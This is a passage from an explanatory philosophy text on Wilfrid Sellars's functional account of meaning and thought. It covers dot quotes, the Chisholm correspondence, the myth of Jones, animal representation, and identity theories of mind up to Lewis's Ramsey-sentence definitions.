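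Sellars also gives great weight to what speakers avoid. Nobody has to say "It is raining" every time it rains, but somebody who says in earnest "It is raining and it is not raining" is not using those words as we do. Speakers acquire these habits from other people, who correct them. (That training comes up again with the software agent.)

Chisholm had argued that when we try to explain reports of thought, we always end up using intentional words again. Sellars claims that, in principle, we could describe all the transitions of a language without using "means" or anything like it. The three lines about "und" come close to doing this for one word. For most words the list would be far too long to write, so in practice we need meaning statements. A pupil who speaks English already knows how "red" functions, so the teacher can refer to that function instead of listing the transitions. But Sellars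 does not write out the list for any word like "red", so he has not shown that a whole language can be described this way.

### Triangularity, lions and pawns

A sentence with an abstract noun is harder for Sellars:

"Dreieckig" (in German) stands for triangularity.

Here the last word does look like a name, and for something other than a word. Many philosophers have believed in such a thing, a property outside space and time that all triangular objects share. If "dreieckig" stands for that property, then a word is related to an abstract entity after all.

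Sellars finds a solution in ordinary grammar. "The lion is tawny" has a singular subject, but it doesn't describe any one lion. We could just as well say "Lions are tawny". Sellars calls phrases like "the lion" *distributive singular terms*, because what we say with them applies to lions individually. "The class of lions" works differently, since a class can have members but cannot be tawny. Similarly, "The pub is the poor man's club" looks like an identity statement, but it means that pubs are poor men's clubs.

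Sellars takes "triangularity" to be another distributive singular term, short for "the •triangular•". He can then rewrite the sentence in two steps:

The "dreieckig" is the German •triangular•.

"Dreieckig"s (in German) are •triangular•s.

So "stands for" is another form of the copula. He suggests that we have this second way of classifying words because it connects with talk of truth. "Triangularity is true of *a*" means that sentences made by suitably joining a •triangular• to the name "*a*" are true. He treats the endings "-ity", "-hood" and "-ness", and the "that" in front of a sentence, as disguised dot quotes of the same sort.

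Sellars paraphrases "The lion is tawny" as "All lions are tawny", but Brandom points out that this is too strong, because one white lion would make the paraphrase false. He finds pawns a better model. "The pawn cannot move backwards" is true because of the rules of chess, regardless of a pawn's material or height. In the same way, the rules for using •triangular•s determine what is true of the •triangular•. *Introduction to Wilfrid Sellars*, which accompanies his Notre Dame lectures, has a diagram that places a word, triangularity and the lion side by side, each as one thing with many particular cases.

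The German philosopher Rudolf Carnap had proposed that "Triangularity is a property" is a disguised way of saying "'Triangular' is a predicate". Brandom explains why this simpler version fails. When a German says "Dreieckigkeit ist eine Eigenschaft", it is unclear whether the paraphrase should mention the English word or the German one. Triangularity would also have been a property even if English had never existed. Dot quotes deal with both difficulties, because •triangular•s occur in many languages. Brandom also counts words of merely possible languages as •triangular•s, to cover the case in which no language had ever existed. This preserves the paraphrase, but anyone who hoped to get rid of abstract properties may doubt that merely possible words are much of an improvement.

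### What Jones says

In "Jones says that Vulcan is round", the relational theorist takes "that Vulcan is round" to name a proposition. Sellars writes the pattern as "Jones says that *fa*", where *a* is a name and *f* a predicate. He takes the that-clause to be a quotation that works like an adverb, describing how Jones speaks. We could turn the quotation into a verb and write that Jones "*fa*"s. English keeps a separate verb because people do different things with the same words, such as asserting or repeating them. With dot quotes, the same report can also describe a Jones who speaks French.

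The "saying" here is thinking out loud, without any audience in mind. A parrot can utter "Two plus two equals four" without saying it in this sense. It is natural to suppose that a person adds an inner act of knowing what the words mean. Sellars instead locates the difference in how the person's utterances hang together with one another and with the situation. (Silent thought needs a further step, which belongs to the case of thought and speech.)

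This makes Sellars a kind of adverbialist, but his adverbs have parts. An •*fa*• consists of an •*f*• joined to an •*a*•. An •isosceles triangular• consists of a •triangular• with an •isosceles• attached, which lets Sellars explain why isosceles triangularity is a species of triangularity. The same structure helps with the many-property problem. Attaching •small• to •planet• and •hot• to •star• gives a different result from attaching •hot• to •planet• and •small• to •star•, so the two astronomers' thoughts differ. And a thought of a small planet is a thought of a planet because it contains a •planet•. This solution requires thoughts to have parts that work like words. Thoughts that people think out loud plainly have such parts, but the claim that silent thoughts have them too needs an argument.

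### Venice, the Queen of the Adriatic and Vulcan

"Venedig" is the German name for Venice, so "Venedig"s are German •Venice•s. The phrase "die Königin der Adria", the Queen of the Adriatic, also refers to Venice, but it is not a •Venice•. It is a description, and it supports inferences that the bare name does not. So to say what a phrase refers to cannot simply be to classify it by its function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the solution from Sellars's book *Science and Metaphysics* (1968):

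There is an S such that "die Königin der Adria" stands for S in German and S is materially equivalent to •Venice•.

The letter S is a placeholder for dot-quoted nouns such as •Venice• and •the Queen of the Adriatic•. Two of these are materially equivalent, roughly, if swapping one for the other never changes the truth of a plain statement about the world. The formula is true because we can put •the Queen of the Adriatic• for S. The German phrase stands for •the Queen of the Adriatic•, which is materially equivalent to •Venice• because Venice is the Queen of the Adriatic. For "Venedig", we can put •Venice• itself for S.

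We can therefore substitute anything materially equivalent in a report of reference, even if Ann doesn't know about the equivalence. We can't do this in a report of what she thinks, because that kind of report classifies her thought by its function.

A critic will ask what makes the two expressions equivalent, if not that both stand in the relation of reference to the same city. Sellars can agree that the city itself makes them equivalent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he held that many causal, spatial and normative relationships connect our uses of words with the world. (One of these, picturing, is discussed with the red cube.) He denied only that "refers to" names one special relation among them.

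Sellars's account of meaning also works for names without bearers, such as "Vulcan", the name of a supposed planet. The French name was "Vulcain", and "Vulcain"s are French •Vulcan•s. This is true if French speakers use "Vulcain" as English speakers use "Vulcan", for example to explain the orbit of Mercury, even though the planet doesn't exist. "Neith", the name of a supposed moon of Venus, has no bearer either, but it differs in meaning from "Vulcan" because astronomers used it differently.

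His formula for reference works less well for names without bearers. Suppose that no plain statement of the form "Vulcan is so-and-so" or "Neith is so-and-so" is true, because neither thing exists. Then swapping the names never changes whether such a statement is true, so •Vulcan• and •Neith• are materially equivalent, and the formula implies that "Vulcain" refers to Neith. The simplest repair is to keep the formula only for names that have bearers, and to say that "Vulcain" means Vulcan but refers to nothing.

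That requires some other account of which names have bearers. According to the encyclopedia, Sellars's standard is that we commit ourselves to the existence of the kinds of things we name and classify in the plain empirical statements we accept. Le Verrier accepted "Vulcan is a planet", so he was committed to Vulcan's existence, and we are not. This standard determines what people are committed to, but astronomers still had to find out whether the planet existed.

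### Do roles bring the relation back?

Sellars mentions that people often asked him what he gained by giving up triangularity only to accept functions, roles and rules. If "und" is an •and•, then it has a certain role, and having a role looks like a relation between a word and something abstract. He replied that he was giving up "nothing but a picture". We can go on talking about triangularity, as long as we see that this is a way of talking about •triangular•s. Talk of roles can be treated the same way, since to describe the role of the pawn is to say what pawns may and may not do.

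Brandom shows why this reply is more than a trick. "Plays the same role as" does express a relation, but it holds between expressions, such as "und" and "and", whereas the relational theorist wanted one between a word and its meaning. We can use such a relation to introduce a name for what the related items share, as geometers do when they go from saying that two lines are parallel to talking about their direction, but we don't have to. A dot-quoted noun applies to all the expressions that play the same role without naming the role, though Brandom admits that he has sometimes written as if it did name one.

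Brandom agrees that when we say that triangularity is a property, we are classifying expressions. His more serious criticism is that this describes what we are *doing*, while Sellars draws a conclusion about what we are *saying*. If a farmer shouts "There's a bull in that field", he is warning us, but what he says is about a bull and not about warnings. Brandom concludes that we could accept the analysis and deny that abstract properties exist, but that the analysis gives us no reason to do so.

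The German lesson has the same gap. The teacher is surely classifying "und", but it takes a further argument to show that she isn't also stating a relation. Sellars can point out that her pupils learn to use "und" without having to identify a second thing that the word is related to. That is a good reason not to believe in such a thing, but it doesn't prove that the teacher's sentence mentions no such thing.

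### Bergmann's basic tie

Bergmann held that an awareness of a red spot has a character that makes it the awareness it is, and that this character means that the spot is red. He took this connection to be basic, not analysable into functions or anything else. He counted it as a matter of logic that the thought that the spot is red means that the spot is red, whether or not it is. Sellars describes this as treating meaning as a "nexus", or tie. The usual example of a tie is exemplification, which is supposed to connect a red spot with the colour red. Philosophers who believe in ties hold that they connect things without needing a further connection to those things, and so avoid the endless regress that Mentalicus raised about instantiating.

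In a footnote, Sellars concedes that his argument depends on assuming that the copula does not stand for a tie. If "Rex is a dog" reports a tie between Rex and doghood, then showing that "means" is a form of the copula would show that meaning is a tie. Their disagreement about "means" rests on a disagreement about "is", so Sellars calls Bergmann mistaken but consistent.

Sellars argued for his view of "is" by inventing a language called Jumblese, which has no predicates. Its speakers might say that Venice is larger than Trieste by writing "Venice" above "Trieste". No word in the inscription could name the relation of being larger, yet a reader learns the same thing from it as from the English sentence. Sellars concluded that the English words "is larger than" also only arrange the two names. Bergmann could reply that the inscription is true only if one city really is larger than the other,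 and that this fact still contains a relation. That seems right, but it concerns what makes the statement true. Jumblese supports Sellars on the narrower question of whether the words must name something.

### The inference about Lescarbault

Prior explained the inference about Lescarbault by letting "for every p" range over positions for sentences. Quine's followers objected that "for every" always ranges over objects. Sellars could answer this objection because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, he understood quantifiers substitutionally. On this reading, a statement beginning "for every p" is true if every sentence we can put for p gives a true result, and one beginning "for some p" is true if at least one does.

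We can substitute the sentence about Vulcan's orbit for p, so Prior's version of the inference is valid even though nothing in it names a proposition. We can also say that Le Verrier believed something false: for some p, Le Verrier believed that p, and it is not the case that p.

This reading runs into trouble when there are too few sentences. Suppose a French astronomer of 1859 believed something that no present English sentence can express. "He believed something" should be true, but no English sentence we put for p will make it true. Dot quotes help because they let us count sentences of other languages. But people may also have beliefs that no actual language can express, and to cover those we would have to include sentences of possible languages. The problem is more serious for ordinary objects. Most grains of sand have no name, so "Some grain of sand is black" could be false on this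 reading even though there are plenty of black grains.

A defender can avoid this last problem by reading "for some p" substitutionally while letting "some grain of sand" range over objects. That is enough for the Lescarbault inference, which then no longer gives a strong reason to believe in propositions. But to cover beliefs that no actual language can express, the defender would need to appeal to merely possible sentences, which are not obviously easier to accept than propositions.

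### When two people share a meaning

A Venetian engineer draws many conclusions from "Venice is sinking" that Ann does not. The American philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore raised this kind of difficulty for inference-based theories of meaning in *Holism: A Shopper's Guide* (1992) and related papers. Some inferences, such as the one from "dog" to "animal", seem to belong to a word's meaning, while others, such as the one from "dog" to "might bite", seem only to reflect what a speaker believes. But Quine had argued that there is no principled line between the two. If there isn't, a theorist who counts any inferences as part of the meaning seems forced to count them all.

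The result is meaning holism, the view that what a word means depends on its connections with all the others. If one person thinks dogs bite and another thinks they don't, they would then mean different things by "dog", and so would not really be disagreeing. But the lack of a principled line between connections that affect meaning and those that don't may not show that all of them do. There is no sharp line between hills and mountains either, and some things are clearly hills. Still, someone who explains meaning by function has to say how much a word's function can differ between two speakers before they mean different things by it.

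Fodor and Lepore also argued from how we understand new phrases. We understand "brown cow" because we understand "brown" and "cow". But someone who thinks brown cows are dangerous will infer danger from "brown cow", though not from either word alone, so the phrase has a role that its parts do not give it. We can exclude that inference as a belief rather than part of the meaning, but only by drawing the kind of distinction that Quine rejected.

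Sellars holds that sameness of function lies on a scale with similarity of function, and that how much of a word's function has to match depends on what we are classifying for. We decide that two games with different materials are the same game if we can describe their moves abstractly enough to fit both. We also compare pieces within a game and across games, as when someone says that the bowler in cricket is like the pitcher in baseball.

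His example is "or". People can use "or" inclusively, so that "tea or coffee" allows both, or exclusively, so that it rules out both. Imagine that Germans used "oder" only inclusively and we used "or" only exclusively. The two words would still share part of their function:

| Inference | "Oder" (inclusive) | "Or" (exclusive) |
|---|---|---|
| From "P or Q" and "not P" to Q | Valid | Valid |
| From P to "P or Q" | Valid | Not valid |
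| From "P or Q" and P to "not Q" | Not valid | Valid |

For some purposes, Sellars says, we might call "oder"s •or•s, because they have enough in common. If we needed an exact match, for example when translating a contract, we would say that they are not •or•s but function similarly. He treats scientific words the same way. "Simultaneous" functions differently in classical physics and in relativity theory, and we can classify both uses as •simultaneous•s or keep them apart. Brandom regards this looseness as a feature. On his reading, Sellars leaves open which similarities count, and we decide as the occasion requires.

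Ordinary translation fits this picture well. Gauker (2025), in *Sellars and Davidson on meaning-matching*, points out that the German "Gewohnheit" can mean a habit or a custom. If a family prays before meals and a German speaker calls this their "Gewohnheit", a translator has to look at what the family does before choosing the English word. Gauker uses the example against the philosopher Donald Davidson, who wanted a theory that derives a statement of truth conditions for every sentence of a language. The example is a weaker objection to Sellars, who can let the choice between •habit• and •custom• vary with the occasion.

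A drawback of Sellars's answer is that we cannot say whether Ann and the engineer think the same thing until we know why someone is asking. They do for a journalist who wants to know how many people think that Venice is sinking, but they may not for a teacher who wants to know whether Ann understands subsidence. How each of them uses the sentence is still a matter of fact, and we choose only how finely to classify those uses.

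Fodor and Lepore objected that similarity of meaning presupposes sameness of meaning. If Ann's thought and the engineer's are similar because both lead to the thought that some Italian city is sinking, then "Italian" and "city" must already mean the same to both women. Sellars can partly reply by appealing to the entry and exit transitions. Both women say "flood" when they see water in the square, and both reach for their boots. We can observe this without first settling what their words mean. This reply works less well for "subsidence", which is further from anything they can see or do.

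### The trouble with "dog"

We could write down the relevant transitions for "und" in three lines, but Gauker doubts that anyone could do this for "dog". We may infer "x is an animal" from "x is a dog", but that doesn't distinguish dogs from cats. We can't infer "x is a dog" from "x is a friendly, furry animal that yelps and growls", because some foxes may fit that description. An entry rule that lets us say "That is a dog" whenever we see a dog in sunlight is no good, since the dog may look like a sheep and we may only glimpse it. We also have no rule that anyone who feels like petting a dog should pet whatever they have just called a dog.

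Gauker exempts logical words from this objection, so "und" was an unusually favourable example. Sellars can answer that a meaning statement doesn't require anyone to list the rules, because the speaker offers a word the listener can already use. This protects his account of what the German teacher says, but it doesn't show that there is a definite body of rules for "dog". Without such rules or something similar, it is unclear what makes her statement about "Hund" true.

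Gauker adds that even a complete set of rules might not explain what language is for. People could reliably say "That's a dog", "That's a horse" or "That's a pig" at the right moments, while the rules let them infer only "How very nice!" from each. They would be classifying the animals correctly, but the classification would be useless to them. So we need to know why a system of rules as a whole helps people deal with the world and with one another. Gauker suggests that explanations of meaning are proposals about how to use words. If someone doesn't know how to respond to the remark that a friend was "dissembling", we can explain that to dissemble is to hide one's feelings without quite lying, and the conversation can go on. People can make such proposals only if they already use language to get things done together. Gauker thinks Sellars neglected this because he modeled thought on a person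 talking to himself.

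## Whether thought or speech comes first

Sellars modelled thought on speech, but most philosophers before him explained speech in terms of thought. When Ann says "Venice is sinking", it is natural to suppose that her words are about Venice because they express a thought about Venice. Roderick Chisholm defended this view in letters he and Sellars exchanged in 1956 and published two years later in "Intentionality and the Mental".

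### The letters

Chisholm began with statements about meaning, such as "'Es regnet' means that it is raining". He proposed that such a statement makes two claims, in this case that German speakers use "Es regnet" to express a certain thought and that this thought is about its raining. If he was right, a full explanation of what it is for words to mean something has to mention thoughts.

Sellars disagreed. He had just written the essay containing the story of Jones, whose neighbours discuss what words mean but have no concept of a thought. Chisholm replied that, with a little reflection, these people would see that their own statements about meaning entail that the speakers have thoughts.

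Sellars had already provided the materials for an answer in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*, where he distinguished what a statement about meaning implies from what it says. If I tell you that "Es regnet" means that it is raining, I imply that the German sentence has much the same causes and effects in Germany as the English one has here. My statement would be useless otherwise, but it isn't shorthand for describing those causes and effects. In the same way, "This is a ten-pound note" implies that shops will accept it, but it is not a prediction about shops. So a statement about meaning could imply that speakers have thoughts without being partly about thoughts.

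Sellars added in the letters that talk about meaning is a distinct kind of talk, as different from describing facts as talk about what people ought to do. Chisholm thought this relocated the puzzle without solving it. It seemed odd to him to attribute such an unusual feature first to marks and noises, and only then to the people who make them.

Later in the exchange, Chisholm set out his position as a series of short claims. Rosenthal (2025) quotes the two most important in *Thought, consciousness, and the given*: thoughts would be about things even if there were no language, and nothing would be about anything if thoughts were not about things. Chisholm conceded that our thoughts would be much cruder without language.

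These claims are plausible, but they do not establish Chisholm's analysis. A gas without molecules would exert no pressure, yet people measured air pressure with barometers, and knew what they meant by "pressure", long before they had a good theory of molecules. Similarly, words could depend on thoughts even if we can understand what words mean without the concept of a thought. Chisholm needed a further argument to show that we need that concept, but in the letters he mostly restated his view.

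### Jones and his theory

Jones and his neighbours speak what Sellars calls a Rylean language, after the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who explained much of our talk about minds as talk about what people do and would do. They can describe public objects and say what would happen if things were different. They can also say what someone's words mean and whether those words are true.

Jones wants to explain why people act intelligently even when silent. When a hungry man says "Here is an edible object" and then eats it, his words seem to explain what he does. But he might just as easily have eaten it in silence. Jones suggests that something like the utterance occurs inside the man in both cases. It leads him to eat, and when he thinks out loud, it also leads him to speak. Jones first calls these inner episodes "inner speech" and later "thoughts".

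Sellars compares Jones's theory of inner speech to the theory that a gas consists of molecules. Physicists explained how gases behave by supposing that gases contain tiny bodies that move and collide as familiar objects do. Such a model needs a commentary on how far the likeness goes, since nobody should expect a molecule to have a colour. In his commentary, Jones says that inner speech makes no sound and does not involve "the wagging of a hidden tongue". It is also not the voice we sometimes seem to hear in our heads. That voice is a kind of imagery, and Sellars thinks we can know what we are thinking without imagery.

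Jones's neighbours already say that an utterance is about rain, and his model extends this vocabulary of meaning to inner episodes. In the terms Sellars developed later, the model also carries over function from speech to thought. An inner episode is an •it is raining• if it does in silent thinking what the sentence "it is raining" does in speech.

The model leaves open what thoughts are made of. Sellars imagines chemists who develop a successful theory before anyone notices electricity, and only later find that some of the things in their theory are electrical. Jones's thoughts could likewise turn out to be events in the brain, although he knows nothing about brains. (What follows if the same thought can occur in different materials belongs to the next case.)

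So far Jones can only infer what people are thinking from what they do. He teaches the theory to his neighbours, including Tom and Dick. When Tom sees Dick look at the sky and pick up an umbrella, he says "Dick is thinking that it is raining". Dick can use the same evidence to say "I am thinking that it is raining". Jones then trains him by applauding when Dick's behaviour strongly supports what he says about himself, and frowning when it does not. Eventually Dick can report his thoughts correctly without watching his own behaviour. He now has a privileged way of knowing his thoughts, but he can still be wrong, and his behaviour is still evidence of what he thinks.

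Sellars's story is meant to show that thoughts can be real, inner and partly private even if we first learn to talk about them by explaining what other people do. He needed to show this because, like Chisholm, he was not a behaviourist about thoughts. Defining thinking as a tendency to act intelligently is usually circular, because we have to mention thinking to say what makes an action intelligent.

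As an argument against Chisholm, however, the story assumes something he denied, that people could understand what words mean without having the concept of a thought. If Chisholm's analysis is correct, such people could not exist, because anyone who fully understood "means" would already have that concept. Sellars made their situation easy to imagine, which is some evidence that it is possible but doesn't prove it, since we can also imagine someone finding the largest prime number, which does not exist.

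### Two ways of coming first

The dispute looks less stark once we separate two kinds of priority. The distinction goes back to Aristotle, who contrasted what comes first in nature with what we know first. One thing is prior to another in the *order of being* if the second depends on the first, and in the *order of knowing* if we have to understand the first to understand the second. Molecules are prior to pressure in the order of being, but the reverse holds in the order of knowing.

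On Rosenthal's reading, Sellars agreed with Chisholm that thoughts are prior in the order of being. Ann's thought comes before the words that express it and helps to cause them. But Sellars held that speech is prior in the order of knowing, since we understand what a thought is by comparing it with something said. Sellars drew the same contrast explicitly for colours. People could not have concepts of the colours of physical objects without colour sensations, but they have to know what it is for a tomato to be red before they can understand what a sensation of red is. Rosenthal thinks the contrast needs some adjustment for colours, but he defends it for thoughts.

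Sellars says his theory is compatible with the view that each meaningful remark comes from an earlier thought, but that children acquire the ability to have such thoughts by learning to speak. Similarly, a chess player usually decides on a move before making it, but she could not have decided on it if she had never learnt the game, probably by moving pieces on a board. If this view of thinking is correct, Chisholm was right that each meaningful remark comes from an earlier thought but wrong that thoughts like ours could have existed without any language.

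### Learning what a thought is by having one

A natural objection to Sellars is that we don't need Jones's theory, because we can find out what thinking is by attending to our conscious thoughts. Rosenthal replies that this runs together two claims. Being conscious of a thought does tell Ann what she is thinking, for example that Venice is sinking. But to be aware of it in this way, she must already be able to classify it as a thought with that content, and her awareness doesn't explain how she learnt to do so. Similarly, a birdwatcher may see at once that a bird is a wren, but that doesn't explain how she learnt what a wren is.

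Some philosophers hold that we are so closely acquainted with our conscious thoughts that they are just as they seem. On that view, we could tell what a thought is from how it seems. Rosenthal objects that our awareness of our thoughts only *seems* direct. If some process inside us produced that awareness, we would not expect to notice the process.

This is a good reason not to assume that consciousness explains everything about how we understand thinking, but it does not show that consciousness contributes nothing. Rosenthal goes further and argues that, since some of our thoughts are unconscious, all of them could have been. His example is the solution to a problem that suddenly occurs to someone, presumably after some unconscious thinking. But the fact that some thoughts are unconscious doesn't show that a person could have only unconscious ones. Kriegel would deny that this is possible,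 because he holds that unconscious states get their aboutness from conscious ones. Sellars doesn't need Rosenthal's claim, because he needs only people who don't yet think of their thoughts *as* thoughts.

### Searle, Grice and a fair test

The American philosopher John Searle sided with Chisholm in his book *Intentionality* (1983). He argued that a belief can exist on its own but meaning something by an utterance cannot, which Sellars could accept. But Searle also claimed that we must be able to define what a speaker means entirely in terms of mental states that do not involve language. He conceded that it helps to start with language, which people already understand, when teaching them about the aboutness of thought, but he considered this only a teaching aid. Rosenthal accuses him of confusing the two orders by inferring, from the fact that thought has to exist first, that we must use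 the concept of thought to explain meaning.

That inference would be a mistake, but Searle's conclusion also has support from the British philosopher Paul Grice. Suppose Ann leaves a wet umbrella in the hall. Her flatmate may work out that it is raining, although Ann did not mean anything by leaving it there. If she instead tells him "It's raining", she intends him to believe it partly because he recognises that she wants him to. Grice proposed in 1957 that meaning something is, roughly, having an intention of this kind. If he was right, Jones's neighbours can't understand what it is for a speaker to mean something until they have the concept of an intention.

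Rosenthal acknowledges that Grice's account conflicts with Sellars's, and traces the objection to the view that consciousness reveals what our thoughts are. Sellars has a more direct reply. He grants that people sometimes use words as a means to an end, but he warns against treating every utterance as a tool for expressing a thought. If Ann reads the newspaper alone and says "Venice is sinking", she may not be trying to get anyone to believe anything. Grice's account has trouble explaining such remarks, and Jones models thoughts on exactly these remarks. Still, people mostly talk to one another, so Sellars's reply defends the model without showing that it covers all speech.

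A better way to decide between Chisholm and Sellars is to see which of them can actually carry out the explanation he promises. Chisholm proposed a test of this kind in 1984, using four statements about a man called John:

1. There is something that John believes to be a horse.
2. John believes that there are horses.
3. There is something that John says is a horse.
4. There is something that John uses a certain name to designate.

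We can start with the first statement and explain the others in terms of belief, or start with the last and work back from the use of words. Chisholm says we can choose between these procedures only by finding out which gives us the simpler set of concepts. This is more cautious than his position in the letters, since it makes the order of explanation depend on how the two theories compare.

Chisholm started with belief. His theory has three undefined mental notions, which he called attributing, considering and endeavouring. He tried to use these notions, rather than terms such as "inner speech", to explain how words refer to things. On his account, the German word "Pferd" refers to horses because people use it to express thoughts about horses.

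Chisholm's theory also assumes that people can already grasp properties, such as being a horse, and attribute them to themselves or other things. Sellars would ask how they became able to do this. He would reject the answer that they noticed what horses have in common, because he held that noticing a kind of thing already requires the concept of that kind. He thought that even a concept as simple as red comes from long training with public objects and other people's reactions. Chisholm could fairly reply that every theory has to start somewhere, and that Sellars's own theory needs a description of a whole language that avoids words such as "means", which Sellars never gave.

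### Smoke and fire

Suppose a dog smells smoke and runs out of a barn. Chisholm can allow that the dog thinks there is a fire. Jones's theory is less helpful here, because it introduces thoughts to explain the behaviour of people who already speak. If thinking requires having learnt a language, the dog has no thoughts, though something in it clearly links the smell to danger.

Sellars developed an answer late in his career. Brandhoff (2011), in *Wilfrid Sellarsʼ Theorie mentaler Repräsentation aus Sicht der neueren Debatte*, traces his idea of a *representational system* to a 1980 book, where it helps explain how minds make contact with the world. In *Mental events*, Sellars (1981) extended the idea to animals and distinguished *propositional form* from *logical form*. A state has propositional form if it picks something out and characterises it. It has logical form if it also involves something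 that works like "not", "if" or "all".

A dog may have a state that we can describe as "smoke here", and this state may regularly lead to another that we can describe as "fire nearby". The dog need not be able to think that *if* there is smoke there is fire, or that there is *no* fire. O'Shea explains that Sellars called systems without logical operators like these "Humean", after David Hume, who held that animals and people often pass from one idea to another by habit. Sellars called systems with such operators "Aristotelian".

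O'Shea uses Jumblese, Sellars's invented language without predicates, to show that a state can pick out a thing and characterise it without having anything like a subject and a predicate. We could say that an object is blue by writing its name in bold type. The letters would identify the object, and the thickness of the type would indicate that it is blue. Similarly, one feature of a state in the dog's brain might pick out a place, and another might characterise the place as smoky.

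This moved Sellars closer to Chisholm, because it allows creatures that have never learnt a language to have states that are about things. He could still keep his view that when we say the dog thinks "smoke here", we are using our own sentence as a sample and claiming that the dog's state functions somewhat like that sentence. The likeness is incomplete, since the dog cannot deny that there is smoke and nobody can ask it for its reasons. But Sellars already allowed similarity of function to come in degrees, so he did not need a sharp line between animals that think and animals that don't.

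The extension raises a difficulty for Sellars's attack on what he called the Myth of the Given, roughly the idea that some states can give us knowledge without our having learnt anything else. If a dog's state can be about smoke without any training in a language, Sellars may seem to have accepted such states after all. Akagi, in *Sellars on Functionalism and Normativity*, defends him against this worry and points out that his functionalism was originally a theory of meaning, which he extended to cognition only late. One reply is that a state can be about smoke without amounting to knowledge. Sellars had argued that to say someone *knows* something is to treat them as able to justify what they say, which goes well beyond what the dog does.

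Human infants are stronger evidence that thought comes before speech, because they go on to learn a language and presumably need some abilities to learn it. In 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung backwards like a drawbridge, with a box behind it. The infants looked longer when the screen seemed to pass through the space where the box should have been than when it stopped at the box. The researchers concluded that infants expect a hidden box to stay where it was. Other psychologists have suggested that the infants were only responding to differences in what they saw, such as how far the screen moved.

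If the first interpretation is correct, infants have expectations about particular objects before they can speak. This would count against the stricter view that all thinking comes from learning to talk, though Sellars's later theory can accommodate it. It would not count against Jones's theory as an account of how we understand thoughts. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sellars held that *knowing* about thoughts, even one's own, requires a language, so an infant could expect the box to be there without knowing that it expects anything.

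### Words from an unknown source

Jones hears what his neighbours say before he has any theory about what goes on inside them. We are in a similar position with a program that produces sentences but whose inner workings we don't yet understand.

Sellars's approach lets us begin with the program's sentences. Suppose it writes "It is raining". If we say that this sentence, as the program uses it, means that it is raining, we imply that the sentence has roughly the same causes and effects in the program as it has among English speakers. This implication would be false if neither the weather nor any report of it made a difference to what the program wrote. If enough of these causes and effects were present, we could then suppose that the program has inner episodes that function like thoughts. We would have a better reason to suppose this if the program, like Jones's neighbours, also acted intelligently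 without producing words.

On Chisholm's view, the program's sentences are about rain only if they express thoughts about rain. Those thoughts might belong to the program, or only to the people who wrote its training text or read its output. (The second possibility, derived intentionality, belongs with Searle's Chinese room.) We therefore cannot show that the program thinks by assuming that it means something by its words. But Chisholm can still treat the words as evidence of thought, as he would with a person. His claim is about what meaning consists in, and it doesn't settle what evidence would show that a program has thoughts.

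The two views also differ over a program that writes "I am thinking about Venice". Chisholm would ask whether the sentence expresses a thought the program has about itself. For Sellars, Dick's remarks about himself became reports because Jones had trained him to make them when other evidence supported them. If a program wrote the sentence only because such words are common in human writing, the sentence would not yet be a report. It could become one if further training made the program write it reliably when there was independent evidence that the program was thinking about Venice.

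## One thought in a human brain, a Martian and a computer

Jones supposed that something like speech goes on inside people when they think, but his theory left open what it is made of. Imagine Ann waiting at a café door with two companions. One is a Martian of a kind the American philosopher David Lewis invented in 1980. It has no neurons, only cavities full of fluid, and when one cavity swells it opens some valves and closes others. The other is a robot controlled by a computer with silicon chips. When it starts to rain, all three put up umbrellas, and if the waiter asks why, each answers that it is raining. Ann thinks that it is raining. Can the other two think so too, when what goes on inside them is so different from what goes on inside her?

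### Thoughts as brain states

In 1956 the British philosopher U. T. Place proposed that consciousness is a process in the brain, and in 1959 J. J. C. Smart, who worked in Australia, defended the idea against a series of objections. They argued that even if pain is a brain process, Ann can know that she is in pain without knowing anything about her brain, just as people knew about lightning before they knew that it was electrical. Smart added that someone who reports an orange after-image is saying only that something is happening in her like what happens when she sees an orange. She isn't saying whether it happens in a brain or a soul, so scientists can find out.

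Place and Smart were mainly concerned with sensations, and Place took belief to be a disposition to behave in certain ways. But we can apply their idea to thoughts too. On *type identity theory*, thinking that it is raining is a type of brain state. A type is a kind and a token is an instance of it, so the word "banana" contains three tokens of one type, the letter "a". On the weaker *token identity theory*, each particular mental act is some physical event, but two people who both think that it is raining may be undergoing different types of physical event.

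Hilary Putnam attacked type identity theory in 1967. If hunger is a type of physical state, as the theory implies, then every hungry creature must be in that state. An octopus can be hungry, but its nervous system evolved separately from ours and has a very different layout. Putnam argued that the theory would be refuted if even one mental state we share with octopuses went with different physical states in the two species. Philosophers call having one mental state go with different physical states *multiple realization*. If it is possible for thoughts, the Martian's lack of neurons doesn't show that it isn't thinking.

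Lewis (1994) warned in *Reduction of Mind* that it is easy to exaggerate how much multiple realization there is. Suppose two calculators of the same design each have a switch that selects which register holds the number to carry. One is set to register A and the other to register B. It is better to say that both machines hold the number in whichever register the switch selects than to say that different states do the carrying. Similarly, a brain scientist might find that humans and octopuses have something in common at a more abstract level. But it is hard to see what a Martian's cavities could have in common with Ann's neurons except what they do.

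### A definition without mental words

Lewis and the Australian philosopher David Armstrong accepted that different creatures might have different physical states, but still wanted to identify Ann's thought with a state of her brain. They began with what the names of mental states mean. Armstrong thought that such a name primarily means a state "apt for bringing about a certain sort of behaviour" and, in some cases, apt to result from a certain sort of stimulus.

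Chisholm's story of the aunt at the railway station shows why this is hard to spell out. Whether Ann's thought leads her to put up an umbrella depends on whether she wants to stay dry, so a definition of the thought has to mention a desire, and a definition of the desire has to mention thoughts. In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, Lewis (1972) showed how to define all the mental terms at once. He compares them to the names a detective uses in telling how X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr. Body, how Y set a time bomb in the attic, how X then met Z in the billiard room, and so on. The listeners have never heard of X, Y or Z, but they understand the names as standing for whoever did these things. If they learn that Plum, Peacock and Mustard did them, and that no other three people did, they must conclude that X is Plum.

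We can do the same with a toy theory that has two mental terms, one input and one output. Let *b* be the thought that it is raining and *d* the desire to stay dry. The input is rain falling nearby, and the output is an umbrella going up:

Rain falling nearby causes *b*, and *b* and *d* together cause an umbrella to go up.

We then replace the two mental terms with variables and say that something fits them:

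∃*x* ∃*y* (rain falling nearby causes *x*, and *x* and *y* together cause an umbrella to go up)

The symbol ∃ means "there is". This is the *Ramsey sentence* of the theory, after the British philosopher Frank Ramsey. It contains no mental words, but it has the same consequences as the original theory for rain and umbrellas. Lewis's definitions add that only one pair of states fits:

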